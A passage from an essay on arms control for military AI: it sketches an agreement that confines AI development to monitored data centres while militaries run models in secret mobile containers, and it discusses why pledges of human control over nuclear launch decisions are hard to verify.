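They sketch an agreement based on their remark that states accept limits on what they build more readily than limits on what they use. Two states would do all their major AI development in large data centres at known locations, under close monitoring. Their armed forces could run finished models in mobile containers whose positions stayed secret. Monitors would confirm that the containers only ran models and did not train them. A state that abandoned the agreement would put its development sites at risk of attack, but neither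 side could hope to destroy the other's military AI in a first strike. The agreement is nearly the opposite of a deployment-only pledge, and it makes sense only if both governments believe that development, rather than use, could shift the balance of power between them.

Pledges about nuclear command are even harder to verify. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not provide for verification. An inspector checking for human control would have to trace an order's path from the warning sensors to the launch crews, and would learn where an enemy could cut it. Even full access might not show whether humans really make the decision, because an officer with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may be only formally in control.

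A pledge not to let software start a nuclear war may hold without inspections, because governments have strong reasons of their own to keep it. The great powers similarly accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons because they saw little to gain from such weapons. But if one party to the pledge came to believe that a faster response was worth the danger, the other would probably have to rely on its spies to find out.
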